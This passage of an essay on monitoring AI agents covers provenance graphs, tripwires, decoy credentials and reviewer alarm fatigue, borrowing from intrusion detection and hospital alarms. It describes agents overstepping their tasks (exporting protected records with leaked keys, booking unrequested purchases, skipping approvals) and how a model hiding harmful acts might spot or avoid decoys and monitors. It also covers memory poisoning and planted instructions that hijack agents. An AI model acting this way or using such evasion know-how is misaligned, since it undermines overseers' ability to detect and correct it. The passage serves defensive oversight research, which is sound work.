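Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson explained many of these difficulties in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), a critique of machine learning in intrusion detection. They argued that machine learning is better at recognizing things similar to what it has already seen than at finding something new. A spam filter, for example, learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, whereas an anomaly detector typically learns only from normal activity and has to treat everything else as suspect.

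Normal network activity also varies so much that most unusual events are harmless. An analyst learns from an alert that something is unusual, but not what it means. Mistakes do more harm here than in book recommendation, because each false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a miss may let an intruder through. Researchers also have little realistic data for training or testing, so it is hard to know how well a detector works.

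Sommer and Paxson recommended aiming anomaly detection at a narrow, well-understood threat. Hopper, which Paxson co-authored, largely does this. It starts from what an intruder has to do, and considers how rare an activity is only when the log doesn't show clearly who was responsible.

### How long intruders stay

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* covers the security company's investigations during 2025. The median dwell time, from the start of an intrusion to its discovery, was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for both espionage cases and cases involving North Korean IT workers. In 52% of investigations, the organization itself first found evidence of the intrusion. Outsiders notified the organization in 34%, and the attackers notified it in 14%.

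These figures come from Mandiant's own cases. They leave out intrusions that nobody has found, so the true dwell time could be longer. They also leave out intrusions that companies handled on their own, which may have been shorter.

An intruder can do a lot of damage in much less than 14 days. The median time between one criminal group breaking in and handing its access to another fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. At the other extreme, intrusions using one stealthy program averaged 393 days. Companies commonly keep logs for 90 days, so they can no longer establish how such an intruder got in. A company that deletes its agents' transcripts after a few weeks could likewise be unable to establish how a slow drift began.

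### From logins to agent actions

Hopper's two features have close equivalents in an agent's run. A monitor can check whether the agent used credentials it was not given for the task, and whether it then reached data or systems outside the task. Either may be harmless on its own, but a run with both deserves a closer look.

Alerting on combinations also reduces the number of alerts. Suppose 50 of the company's 1,000 daily runs use a password they found, and 50 send a file outside the company. If the two are unrelated, only two or three runs a day do both, well within a budget of ten alerts. But if a legitimate job such as publishing software regularly needs both, the number could be closer to 50. A stricter rule would flag a run only if the password it found gave access to the data it sent, but the monitor would need a record of where that data came from.

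The trail may also cross several runs, for example when an always-on agent saves a password in its notes and uses it days later. A time limit like Hopper's is a poor way to connect these events. When Hopper's limit was doubled to 48 hours, recall fell to 89.9% with the same nine false alarms a day, and even 48 hours is too short for Prakash's purchasing agent, which waits three weeks for its goods. Recording which run wrote each saved note and what information the note came from would be more reliable.

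Hopper has to guess which login led to which, and its guesses contributed to about half of the false alarms on unclear paths. The software that runs an agent can record some of these connections directly. For each value that an agent passes to a tool, *Agent-Sentry* (2026) records the user request or earlier tool call that supplied it. It also counts how many untrusted sources in a row led to the value. If an agent follows a link from one web page to another and copies an account number from the second, the count is two. The system treats a value with no known source as hostile.

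An ordinary log of tool calls doesn't show what caused each call. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes two hijacked runs with identical logs, in which the agent recalls a saved fact, drafts an email and sends it. In one run the saved fact caused the email, while in the other the instruction came from elsewhere, so an investigator with only the log couldn't tell what caused the email.

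### Causal graphs for agents

Several systems from 2025 and 2026 apply causal graphs or similar tracking to agents. *Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems* (2026) adds agents, their messages and their tool requests to the usual graph of programs and files, which connects what agents tell each other with what happens on the computer. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) independently generates a clean graph and compares it with a graph of the agent's actual reasoning and sources. Differences suggest that someone has hijacked the agent.

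Other systems monitor the agent as it runs. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) introduced Fides, which labels data by how confidential and trustworthy it is, keeps track of the labels as the agent works, and enforces rules about where the data may go. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of this research, stresses that behavior can be unsafe because of what influenced it, not just what it contains. For example, an email with harmless text may still be a problem if an untrusted document determined its recipients.

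NeuroTaint (Cai and Wen, 2026, *Ghost in the Agent*), by contrast, works after the fact. It is designed to follow information even when an agent rewords it, acts on it without copying it, or saves it for a later session. On 400 test scenarios covering 20 agent frameworks, it was substantially better than Fides at detecting when information from a given source reached a sensitive action.

Much of this work concerns outsiders who plant instructions. In the reporting-tool example, nobody planted anything and the settings file was the company's own, so a system that tracked only untrusted sources would not flag anything. A system that also tracked confidential data could stop the upload. A causal graph, like a ledger, can also reveal some omissions, such as an order that doesn't trace back to a manager's approval.

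### Where the comparison breaks down

Hopper relies on people's habits. At Dropbox, over 90% of machines received logins from no more than ten others, and employees mostly used the few machines their jobs required. It is therefore reasonable to treat a machine that an employee hasn't used in a month as one they shouldn't use. But an agent may repair a reporting tool in the morning and check contracts in the afternoon, using different files for each task. Its history is a poor guide to what it is allowed to do, so the company would have to specify which systems and data each task covers.

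Like the sequential tests, detectors that learn normal behavior have to start again when the model changes. Many causal-graph detectors set their threshold at the highest score in a sample of normal activity. Moon and colleagues show that if new harmless cases resemble the sample, the expected number of false alarms is the number of new cases divided by one more than the sample size. With a sample of 1,000 runs, the next 10,000 harmless runs would produce about ten false alarms. If the company has only 100 runs from a new model, the next 10,000 harmless runs would produce about 99.

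Agents also make it harder to decide which earlier event caused a later one. Hopper usually has only a few earlier logins to consider, but an agent may have read 500 files before it writes an email, and any of them could have influenced the email. A monitor that counts all 500 as causes will trace nearly every email back to something confidential or untrusted, while one that counts only exact copies will miss anything the agent has put in its own words. NeuroTaint tries to avoid both problems, but test scenarios can't show how many alerts a day it would raise in ordinary work.

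## Tripwires and decoys

Unlike Hopper and the causal-graph systems, a tripwire doesn't have to identify which ordinary events together cause harm, because it alerts on an event that should have no legitimate cause.

A monitor that checks every action can raise a false alarm on any of them, so false alarms build up as a run gets longer. Most actions can't set off a tripwire, however. An agent can edit files all day without trying a decoy password, so the decoy's false alarms increase only if longer runs give the agent more occasions to try it.

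Suppose that, at the company with 1,000 runs a day, 40% of harmful runs and one in 5,000 harmless runs set off a tripwire. With one harmful run a day, the tripwire produces an average of 0.4 true alerts and 0.2 false ones a day, a precision of 67%. The whole-run monitor described earlier had a precision of 4% but caught 90% of harmful runs. The tripwire figures are invented, and the real rates depend heavily on what sets off the tripwire and where it is.

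### Kinds of tripwire

One of the oldest kinds of tripwire checks whether files have changed. Gene Kim and Gene Spafford released the program Tripwire in November 1992, and their *Experiences with Tripwire* (1994) reports that thousands of sites were using it. The program computes checksums, short fingerprints of a file's contents, and compares them with earlier ones. It also detects changed permissions and added or deleted files. In an example from Kim and Spafford's *Monitoring File System Integrity with Tripwire*, an administrator finds that someone logged in to several machines at 3 a.m. with full privileges and deleted the audit files before leaving. Comparing the files with their earlier state could still show what the intruder changed.

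For agents, this method suits files that no task requires them to change, such as the monitor's settings, the list of permissions and the record of past actions. It doesn't help with code the agent is meant to edit. The company also has to keep the original checksums where the agent can't replace them.

Decoys are fake things that real work never needs. *PHANTOM* (2026) lists fake user accounts, files, database records and credentials, as well as "honeywords", which are false passwords mixed into a password database. A thief who cracks the database can't tell which passwords are real, and the server raises an alert if the thief tries a false one. In *Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents*, Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues proposed using fake documents to catch insiders, who already have access.

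*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) describes a design for agents in which the software that runs the tools holds the real credentials and the model sees only decoys. The model then has no legitimate reason to reveal any credential it has seen. However, the design doesn't cover credentials that the model passes to its tools, which is probably how a coding agent would use one.

Other tripwires need no deception. A company can raise an alert whenever an agent creates an administrator account, scans the internal network for open ports or contacts an address that isn't on a permitted list. These rules work even if everyone knows about them, but only if legitimate tasks never break them. If one agent's job is to set up administrator accounts, the company has to exempt that agent or put up with the alerts.

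### Planted accounts at 2,300 websites

UC San Diego's *Computer Scientists Develop Simple Tool to Detect Website Data Breach* (2017) describes how Joe DeBlasio, Alex Snoeren and colleagues field-tested planted accounts with a tool called Tripwire. They registered accounts at about 2,300 websites, each with its own email address and the same password as that email account. If a stranger logged in to the email account, the website had almost certainly leaked the password. Over 18 months, the test revealed breaches at 19 sites, including one with more than 45 million active customers.

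As a control, the researchers had over 100,000 other email accounts at the same provider that they never used on any website, and nobody logged in to any of them. By the rule of three, the rate of unexplained logins was probably below 3 in 100,000 accounts, or less than one expected false alarm among the roughly 8,400 addresses they did use.

The researchers also looked at 50 publicly known breaches that their tool had missed. In every case, they had no working account at the site, so none of the misses came from an intruder finding a planted account and leaving it alone. Some sites were too small to make their list or weren't in English, and others had registration forms that their program couldn't complete.

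An alert showed that a password had leaked but not how. The company with 45 million customers hired outside investigators, who found no trace of a breach. None of the 19 sites told its customers about the researchers' findings. A tripwire is therefore much more useful alongside a full record of the run. In the system described in *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), touching a decoy starts an automated investigation that gathers related records, rather than only adding an alert to a queue. The paper warns that an intruder can influence some of the log's contents and could use them to plant instructions for the investigating model.

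### How many decoys are enough

If a fraction q of the things an agent could touch are decoys, and it touches m of them at random, the chance that it meets at least one decoy is about

1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

If 20 of 1,000 files, accounts and machines are decoys, q is 2%. An agent that touches 50 of the 1,000 has about a 64% chance of touching at least one decoy.

| Assets touched at random | 20 decoys in 1,000 | 50 decoys in 1,000 |
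|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% |
| 5 | 10% | 23% |
| 50 | 64% | 92% |
| 100 | 87% | 99% |

An agent that goes straight to its target will almost never meet a decoy, however many there are elsewhere. But intruders who have to search don't choose where to look at random, and defenders can take advantage of that.

Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analyzed the Tularosa study, in which 139 professional security testers each spent a day attacking a simulated network. Of the 123 testers included in the analysis, 60 attacked a network with 50 decoys alongside its 50 real machines. All 60 set off a decoy alert before they reported breaking into a real machine.

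This is less impressive than it sounds, because half the machines were decoys and a single packet of data sent to one raised an alert. Anyone who scanned the whole network would have touched every decoy. An earlier trial is more informative about sparse decoys. Ferguson-Walter (2022), in *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception*, reports that a team of three testers aimed 83% of their attacks at decoys, which made up only 19% of the machines. The testers chose whatever looked most vulnerable.

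Placement mattered even more in the experiments in *Towards Effective Masquerade Attack Detection* (Ben Salem, 2012). Forty people played intruders looking for valuable information on a computer with more than 100,000 files, of which between 10 and 40 were decoys. All 40 people opened a decoy within ten minutes, 27 of them within two. With ten decoys, an intruder who opened 500 files at random would have had a 5% chance of finding a decoy. The most successful decoys were in prominent folders on the desktop, and nobody opened the decoys in nine of the 40 locations.

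### When harmless work touches a decoy

Ben Salem also asked 52 computer science students to put decoys on their own computers for about a week, in four groups of 13:

| Decoys per computer | Accidental touches in the group | Equivalent for 1,000 people, per week |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 150 |
| 20 | 6 | 460 |
| 30 | 9 | 690 |
| 40 | 24 | 1,850 |

The students knew which files were fake because they had placed them. Some of the touches probably came from media players that open every file in a folder to look for music. Agents may also open decoys without singling them out, because a single text search can open every file in a directory.

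The coverage formula applies to harmless runs too. If all the company's agents explored at random and touched 50 assets each, about 640 of its 1,000 daily runs would touch at least one of the 20 decoys. A decoy is useful only if harmful runs are the only ones that reach it.

Voris, Boggs and Stolfo proposed writing decoy documents in a foreign language so that staff would see at once that they were fake. This would probably work less well with language models, which can read many languages. A company could tell its agents which files are decoys, but a model that was deliberately hiding harmful acts would then know too.

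A better solution may be to raise the alert when an agent uses a decoy password, rather than when it opens the file containing it. This would remove most accidental alerts, but the company would not learn about an agent that read the file and never used the password. Ben Salem instead checked for decoy touches when someone's searches looked unusual, which modestly cut the false positive rate from 1.12% to 0.77%.

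### How AI agents respond to bait

In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested decoys on small AI models told to export protected records. In the first test, a web page accidentally revealed the real key to the records, and the decoys were elsewhere. In both decoy setups, each run only once, the model found the key and exported the records in six requests without touching a decoy.

For the next test, Ghifiardi put a decoy key where the real one had been, and compared this with simply removing the page:

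| Setup | Records exported | Agent detected and cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Real key exposed | 20 of 20 sessions | 0 of 20 |
| Page removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Decoy key in place of the real one | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Fixing the leak was enough to protect the records, so the decoy served only to reveal which agent had tried to take them. The agents had been told where to look, which made them more likely to find the decoy than they would be in a real network.

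A harmless agent also visited the page and, although its instructions contained the correct key, chose the one that appeared to have leaked and lost its access. Ghifiardi concludes that touching a decoy is strong but not conclusive evidence against an AI agent. This case is a false alarm if the company wants to detect only harmful intent, but not if it wants to detect any use of credentials the agent was not given, which is one of the two warning signs borrowed from Hopper.

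Some newer decoys adapt to the agent. *AgentSnare* (2026) creates fake files and services as an attacking agent explores, while *AgentTrap* (2026) gives the agent fake responses that build on each other. Both try to keep an attacker away from the real target. *AgentTrap* leaves the effect on legitimate users to future work, so it is not yet clear whether such a system could run alongside a company's own agents. Other decoys contain instructions meant to make an attacking agent reveal or sabotage itself, but *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that developers increasingly train models to resist such instructions.

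### Decoys that agents know about

Knowing that decoys exist does not necessarily help an intruder. In the Tularosa study, some testers were told that the network might contain deception. When decoys were present, these testers set off their first alert after 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for those who hadn't been told, apparently because some went looking for the deception. But only 11 of the 30 warned testers tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of the 30 unwarned testers. A warning may therefore weaken alerts that depend on someone using a decoy more than it weakens alerts set off by any contact with one.

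Detailed knowledge is more damaging. When the three testers in the earlier trial received the decoy system's user guide, they avoided setting off alerts but had to use slower methods. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) points out that an AI agent, unlike a fixed attack script, can reconsider a target once it suspects a decoy. But an agent may not always do so. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites research in which agents kept acting on traps they said they had recognized.

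A model could learn to recognize a company's decoys from old transcripts in its training data, so the company should change its decoys regularly and exclude transcripts that mention them from training.

Decoys may also make agents suspicious of real systems. At one point in the earlier trial, the researchers told the testers that there were decoys when there were none. The testers confidently identified real machines as fake and never realized that there were no decoys. A model that often encounters decoys might similarly come to treat real work as a test. Its behavior in tests would then be a poorer guide to its behavior elsewhere, and it might damage a real database because it believed the database was fake. This is speculative, but it is a reason to prefer tripwires that don't require deception when they would work equally well.

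### Which harms set off a tripwire

A tripwire can catch a single conspicuous act if someone anticipated it. A general rule can easily cover deleting backups or creating an administrator account. The agent that booked a hotel when asked only to compare prices is harder to catch, because booking is legitimate in other tasks. The company would need a rule for that task, and if it knew that the task involved no payments, it could withhold the payment tool instead.

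One tripwire in the right place may be enough to catch a chain of ordinary-looking steps. In the reporting-tool example, a list of permitted destinations would work better than a decoy password in the settings file, because an honest agent might need that password to connect to the database and test its repair. The list would catch the upload, the last step in the chain, and a live check could block it before any customer data left the company. But if other teams regularly used the same outside service, that service would probably be on the list and the upload would go through.

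Slow drift, such as the stock-ordering agent's failure to request approval, usually doesn't set off a tripwire or decoy. The company can add a tripwire for this case by having the ordering system raise an alert for any order without a recorded approval. This reliably catches the omission, but someone has to anticipate it.

An agent can cause harm without exceeding its permissions. For example, an agent that is allowed to send email might send private notes to the wrong colleague without using a decoy, a forbidden address or a new account. More tripwires would do little to catch this kind of mistake, so a monitor still has to read the content.

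### Stopping a run automatically

Because the tripwires rarely raise false alarms, the company can act on their alerts without waiting for a person. Automatically stopping every run that the whole-run monitor flags would interrupt about 20 harmless runs a day, while doing the same with the tripwires would interrupt one every five days. At the tripwires' precision of 67%, stopping flagged runs is worthwhile if the harm prevented by stopping a harmful run is more than half the harm done by interrupting a harmless one. For the monitor, the harm prevented would have to be more than about 22 times the harm done.

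Speed is the main advantage. In some of Mandiant's cases, criminals handed over their access within seconds, which left no time for a person to investigate. Ghifiardi connected a decoy login service to the system that controlled access to the records. About 0.3 seconds after an attacker began to log in to the decoy, the system refused the attacker's next request, even though the attacker had a valid key. A legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. The 0.3-second figure comes from a single run, but even a delay ten times as long would be much shorter than human review.

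The harm a false alarm does depends on how the system stops the agent. Ghifiardi's system cut off only the client that touched the decoy and restored its access after 15 minutes. This limits the damage from mistakes and from outsiders who might lure a harmless agent to a decoy to have it stopped. But if an agent works unattended overnight, restoring access after 15 minutes would let a harmful run continue.

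It would be safer to pause a long run until a person has looked at the alert. The software should pause it between actions, because stopping partway through a database change could do damage. With the durable execution that Prakash recommends, a harmless run could resume from its last saved step and lose only the waiting time. At 0.6 alerts a day, the company's reviewers could investigate each one without using much of their budget of ten.

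## Hospital alarms and the search for rare targets

A true alert is useless if the reviewer dismisses it. Most of the calculations so far assumed that reviewers recognize true alerts. But people searching for something rare often miss it even when it is in plain view, and they tend to miss a larger share of cases as it gets rarer. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Hospital staff have a related problem, because monitors sound alarms throughout their shifts and few of the alarms require action.

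### Rare targets in the laboratory

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for targets in a simulated airport baggage screening task. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) recounts. Rare targets are missed more often even when people can look at each image for as long as they like.

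*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes three possible reasons why people are more likely to miss rare targets: they may stop searching sooner, demand stronger evidence before they call something a target, or look less often at the things that most resemble one. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that habit can also contribute, because people who keep answering "no" may start to give that answer too quickly.

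Extremely rare targets are even harder to find. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a luggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time. Thirty of the items appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found those only 27% of the time. These rates are for individual items, and players were finding other items throughout. Similarly, a reviewer who often sees agents use passwords they found might keep noticing that but miss an agent switching off a backup, if that happens only once a year.

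Experiments with text are more relevant to reading an agent's transcript than experiments with pictures of suitcases, but the evidence from them is thin and mixed. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, gave participants 300 emails to handle in a simulated office job, with attacks making up 1%, 5% or 20% of them. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. However, that rate meant only three attacks per person, and there were only 33 participants, all students, according to Kaspersky's *Phishing psychology* (2019). Wei (2023), in *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, tried to replicate the result with real emails at rates of 1%, 3%, 5% and 20%, and found no significant difference in how many attacks people missed.

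Sawyer and Hancock also describe a "prevalence paradox": as automatic filters block more attacks, the remaining ones become rarer and people become more likely to miss them. A filter that removes harmless cases instead makes harmful ones a larger share of what people review. In the earlier example, one run in 1,000 was harmful, but about 4% of the whole-run monitor's alerts were true, and a second monitor raised that share to about 45%. If the low-prevalence effect applies to transcripts, staged review should also help reviewers recognize more of the harm that reaches them, a benefit the earlier arithmetic left out.

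### Radiologists and rare cancers

A good test of experts at work comes from breast cancer screening, where about 0.3% of patients have cancer. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old cases, half of them with cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cancers to only about 1%. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in one laboratory session.

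| Setting | Share of cases with cancer | Cancers missed | Healthy cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal work | about 1% | 30% | 20% |
| Laboratory | 50% | 12% | 27% |

The difference in false alarms could be due to chance, but the difference in misses is unlikely to be. Radiologists missed 15 cancers in normal work, and seven of these were found by all six laboratory readers. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than the number of cancers, because the laboratory readers knew they were in a study and that their answers would not affect any patient. Evans and colleagues think this knowledge would have made the readers less careful, so they doubt that it explains the result.

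If people reviewing agent runs performed like these radiologists, human review would lower the whole-run monitor's recall from 90% to 79% under laboratory conditions and to 63% under normal ones.

Other studies of radiologists found a weaker effect or none. Evans and colleagues cite laboratory work by Gur and colleagues in which the share of abnormal cases did not affect the AUC, which measures how well readers rank abnormal cases above normal ones. A later analysis of the same data found that the share did affect readers' confidence ratings. The results are compatible because readers can rank cases equally well and still report fewer of them as abnormal.

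In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, Reed, Ryan and colleagues gave 22 experienced radiologists the same 30 chest images, 15 of them abnormal, and varied how many abnormal images the radiologists expected. According to Health Imaging's *Radiology*, they found no evidence that expectations affected accuracy. But radiologists in this study and a similar one spent 8 to 10 seconds on each normal image when they expected the fewest abnormalities, and 17 to 18 seconds when they expected the most, according to *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability*. The lowest expected rate was 30%, so these studies provide little evidence about how radiologists search when they expect only 1% of images to be abnormal.

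*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2013) found the opposite. Radiologists looked for three kinds of lesion that appeared in between 2% and 40% of images, and they missed the most common kind most often. Expertise may therefore change the effect, but the only one of these studies with a realistic share of real cancers in a working clinic found a large effect.

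### How much evidence a reviewer should demand

It is often sensible to ask for stronger evidence of rare things. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks they have seen a flying saucer. But demanding stronger evidence is a mistake when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

The odds rule from earlier shows how far off a reviewer's standard for escalating alerts can be. About one in 23 of the whole-run monitor's alerts is true, so the odds are 1 to 22. A reviewer who escalates only when harm seems more likely than not needs evidence with a likelihood ratio above 22. If missing a harmful run is 100 times as bad as escalating a harmless one, the threshold should be 22/100, or 0.22. The reviewer should then escalate even when the details in the transcript are four times as common in harmless runs as in harmful ones. Few people would do that by instinct, so a company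 should tell reviewers how bad it considers a miss and give examples of borderline alerts to escalate.

### Artificial threats at airports

Airports have the same problem, since hardly any bags contain a bomb. Many use threat image projection, which inserts an X-ray picture of a weapon or explosive into the image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener responds, the system reveals that the threat was artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, write that the system is meant to make threats more common, give screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get, and measure how many threats each screener finds. Under an EU rule, screeners at many airports who find too few threats must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

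Experiments suggest that planting targets can improve detection as well as measure it. Becker and colleagues had people look for a letter T among Ls in 250 ordinary trials, 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 trials with a planted T, each followed by feedback, helped people find more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, without a significant rise in false alarms.

The improvement was narrow, however. When people had to look for either a T or an O and every planted target was the same letter, they got no better at finding the other. In a further experiment, 80% of the planted targets were one letter and 20% the other. Overall detection rose from 68% to 76%, but eye tracking showed that people examined about the same number of items as before and had started to look first at shapes resembling the letter they saw most often. A final experiment suggested that planted targets help by making targets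 seem more common, rather than by giving feedback.

Planted cases for agent reviewers, like the planted transcripts some AI companies use, should therefore cover every kind of harm the reviewers need to catch. These harms include slow drift and missing approvals, which are much harder to fake than a stolen password.

Many other remedies have failed. Becker and colleagues list several, including showing people which parts of an image they hadn't looked at, splitting the image in two, and making people wait before answering. Having two people search has produced mixed results. The effect disappeared when researchers asked people to pick the item that most resembled the target instead of asking whether a target was present. But it returned when people then had to decide whether the item they had picked was really a target. Asking a reviewer for the most suspicious action in a run might help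 to locate the harm, but the reviewer could still wrongly dismiss it.

Planting targets also has drawbacks. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of the seven remedies Wolfe and colleagues tried, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare ones, and these bursts also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting targets did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

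Artificial threats can also give a misleading measure if they look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners at a European airport rate 600 inserted images, and 34% had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems were much more common when the threat was placed on loose items in a tray than when it was placed in a bag. Screeners may learn to spot these flaws instead of looking for weapons.

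At that airport, screeners found 88% of the artificial threats. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a report of baggage screeners missing as many as 95% of targets. The figures come from different places and probably from threats of very different difficulty, so the gap can't be attributed to the flaws alone. The gap is still a good reason to have a red team occasionally test reviewers with complete, realistic runs.

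### A month of alarms in five intensive care units

Hospital monitors measure heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and oxygen continuously, and raise an alarm when a reading crosses a limit or the rhythm looks abnormal. Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). The 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 audible alarms per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

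Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 alarms of six kinds, all warning of abnormal heart rhythms. Two of the scientists independently rated a sample and agreed 95% of the time.

| Alarm | Number | False |
|---|---|---|
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular fibrillation (the heart quivers instead of pumping) | 158 | 32% |
| Ventricular tachycardia (a dangerously fast rhythm) | 3,861 | 87% |
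| Accelerated ventricular rhythm (a milder disturbance) | 4,361 | 95% |
| Pause (no beat for three seconds) | 2,239 | 88% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (a slow rhythm) | 1,260 | 97% |
| All six | 12,671 | 89% |

One patient, whose heartbeat gave a weak signal in most of the monitor's channels, set off 5,725 (45%) of these alarms. Even if all of them were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms must have been false too.

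A true alarm may still be useless. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* explains that an alarm is actionable if someone needs to respond to it. A brief dip in oxygen that corrects itself is real but not actionable. Drew and colleagues found 502 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia. One patient set off 334 of them, and an implanted device quickly ended each episode. Of the other 168, only 12 lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines call for drug treatment. Those 12 were about one in 320 of all the ventricular tachycardia alarms, true and false. All 12 were life-threatening. They came from six patients, five of whom died, including three with orders not to resuscitate.

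Other hospitals report similar proportions. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a 2026 review, reports that about 72% to 99% of alarms in earlier observational studies were non-actionable, meaning they needed no response. More recent reviews put the share at up to 94%. The range is wide partly because units treat different patients and use different alarm settings.

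Some of the false alarms were hard to recognize from what staff could see. Brushing one's teeth can produce a signal that looks like a deadly rhythm. In 8 of the 51 false alarms for ventricular fibrillation, only one of seven channels showed the normal heartbeat, and often that channel wasn't on the bedside screen. Someone reviewing an agent's run could make the same mistake with an excerpt that shows a file deletion but omits the user's request for it two hours earlier. An alert should therefore include the parts of the record that might explain the suspicious behavior, as well as the behavior itself.

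### Slow responses and the idea of fatigue

Drew and colleagues describe a patient whose death brought the problem to public attention in 2010. Several low-heart-rate alarms preceded the patient's cardiac arrest, but nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. Federal investigators blamed alarm fatigue, meaning that too many alarms had desensitized staff.

The most direct evidence comes from a study in which Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at work in a children's hospital. The nurses responded more slowly when there had been more non-actionable alarms in the preceding two hours. The study measured response times, and fatigue is only one possible explanation for the delay. Patients who need a lot of care set off more alarms and also keep nurses busier. Nurses may also judge, often correctly, that an alarm can wait.

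Response times also depend on who is in the room. In *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, a study of a neonatal unit, nurses were already in the patient's room for 35% of critical alarms, and their care of the infants probably set off many of these alarms. Many nurses said they responded faster when parents were present. But in a children's hospital, nurses responded faster when parents were absent. A slow response may therefore mean that the nurse knows someone is watching the child.

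The explanation matters because it determines the remedy. Shorter shifts help tired reviewers, but reviewers who have learned that most alerts are false will still expect false alerts after they rest, so they need better alerts.

Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied the reminders that a medical records system shows doctors in clinics, a setting closer to an alert queue. Doctors became less likely to accept reminders as they received more of them, particularly when they were repeats for the same patient. For agents, this suggests combining repeated alerts about the same run into one, and alerting again only when something has changed.

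A company could also test the causes directly, which a hospital could hardly do because it would have to send some nurses extra false alarms on purpose. The company's software controls which alerts each reviewer sees, so the company could randomly vary the share of false alerts from week to week, include the same number of planted cases each week, and compare how many of them the reviewers catch.

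### Reducing the number of alarms

The simplest approach to alarm fatigue is to change the default settings. In *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, a heart and transplant unit turned off alarms for several minor rhythm disturbances, added a ten-second delay to low-oxygen alarms and trained its nurses. These steps were not enough to reduce alarm fatigue.

Delaying alarms works well when most problems are brief. One unit in Drew and colleagues' study monitored the ST segment, a part of the heart's signal that can show a shortage of blood to the heart muscle. The unit had about 200 ST alarms a day. 80% lasted less than 30 seconds, and only 9% lasted more than a minute. The standard sign of a shortage is a change that lasts at least a minute. A one-minute delay would cut the alarms to about 17 a day, but each would come a minute later.

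Records alone may not show that delaying an alarm is safe. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* found that 67% of lower-priority oxygen alarms stopped without anyone silencing them. But the record didn't show whether the infants had recovered unaided or a nurse had repositioned them or given them more oxygen. If a nurse had intervened, delaying the alarm would have postponed care that the infant needed.

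Adjusting the settings to the patient can remove many alarms at once. One patient in Drew and colleagues' study had a persistent irregular heartbeat, with a rate usually just above the default limit of 130. The monitor raised more than 30,000 alarms in six days for these two known conditions. The nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and silenced the irregular-heartbeat alarm. Drew and colleagues recommend that monitors report an irregular heartbeat of this kind only when it starts or stops.

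Nurses may leave alarm limits unadjusted because of competing demands and alarm fatigue, as Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues (2018) point out in *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*. They tested software to help nurses adjust the limits in a 56-bed unit. An overloaded team may therefore be less likely to fix the settings that overload it. A company should give the job of adjusting its agent monitors to someone who doesn't also have to clear the day's alerts.

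Before-and-after comparisons can mislead. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that 79.5% of 694 alarms were false before nurses attended workshops, compared with 48.9% of 522 afterwards. But the same figures imply that the number of true alarms nearly doubled. Training nurses wouldn't make patients sicker, so the two periods probably differed in other ways, such as which patients were in the unit.

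There is much less evidence that fewer alarms make patients safer. In a 2016 review, Paine and colleagues considered wider limits and delays promising but unproven. The benefit is hard to prove because the outcomes that matter are rare. In the five units that Drew and colleagues studied, 17 patients had a cardiac or respiratory arrest in a month. If missed alarms contributed to one arrest in ten and a new system prevented all of those, the monthly number would fall to about 15. Chance alone commonly moves such a number by four in either direction, so it would take years to detect the improvement. A company with one serious incident a year also cannot tell from its incident count whether a change to its alerts helped.

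### A sepsis model and its advertised accuracy

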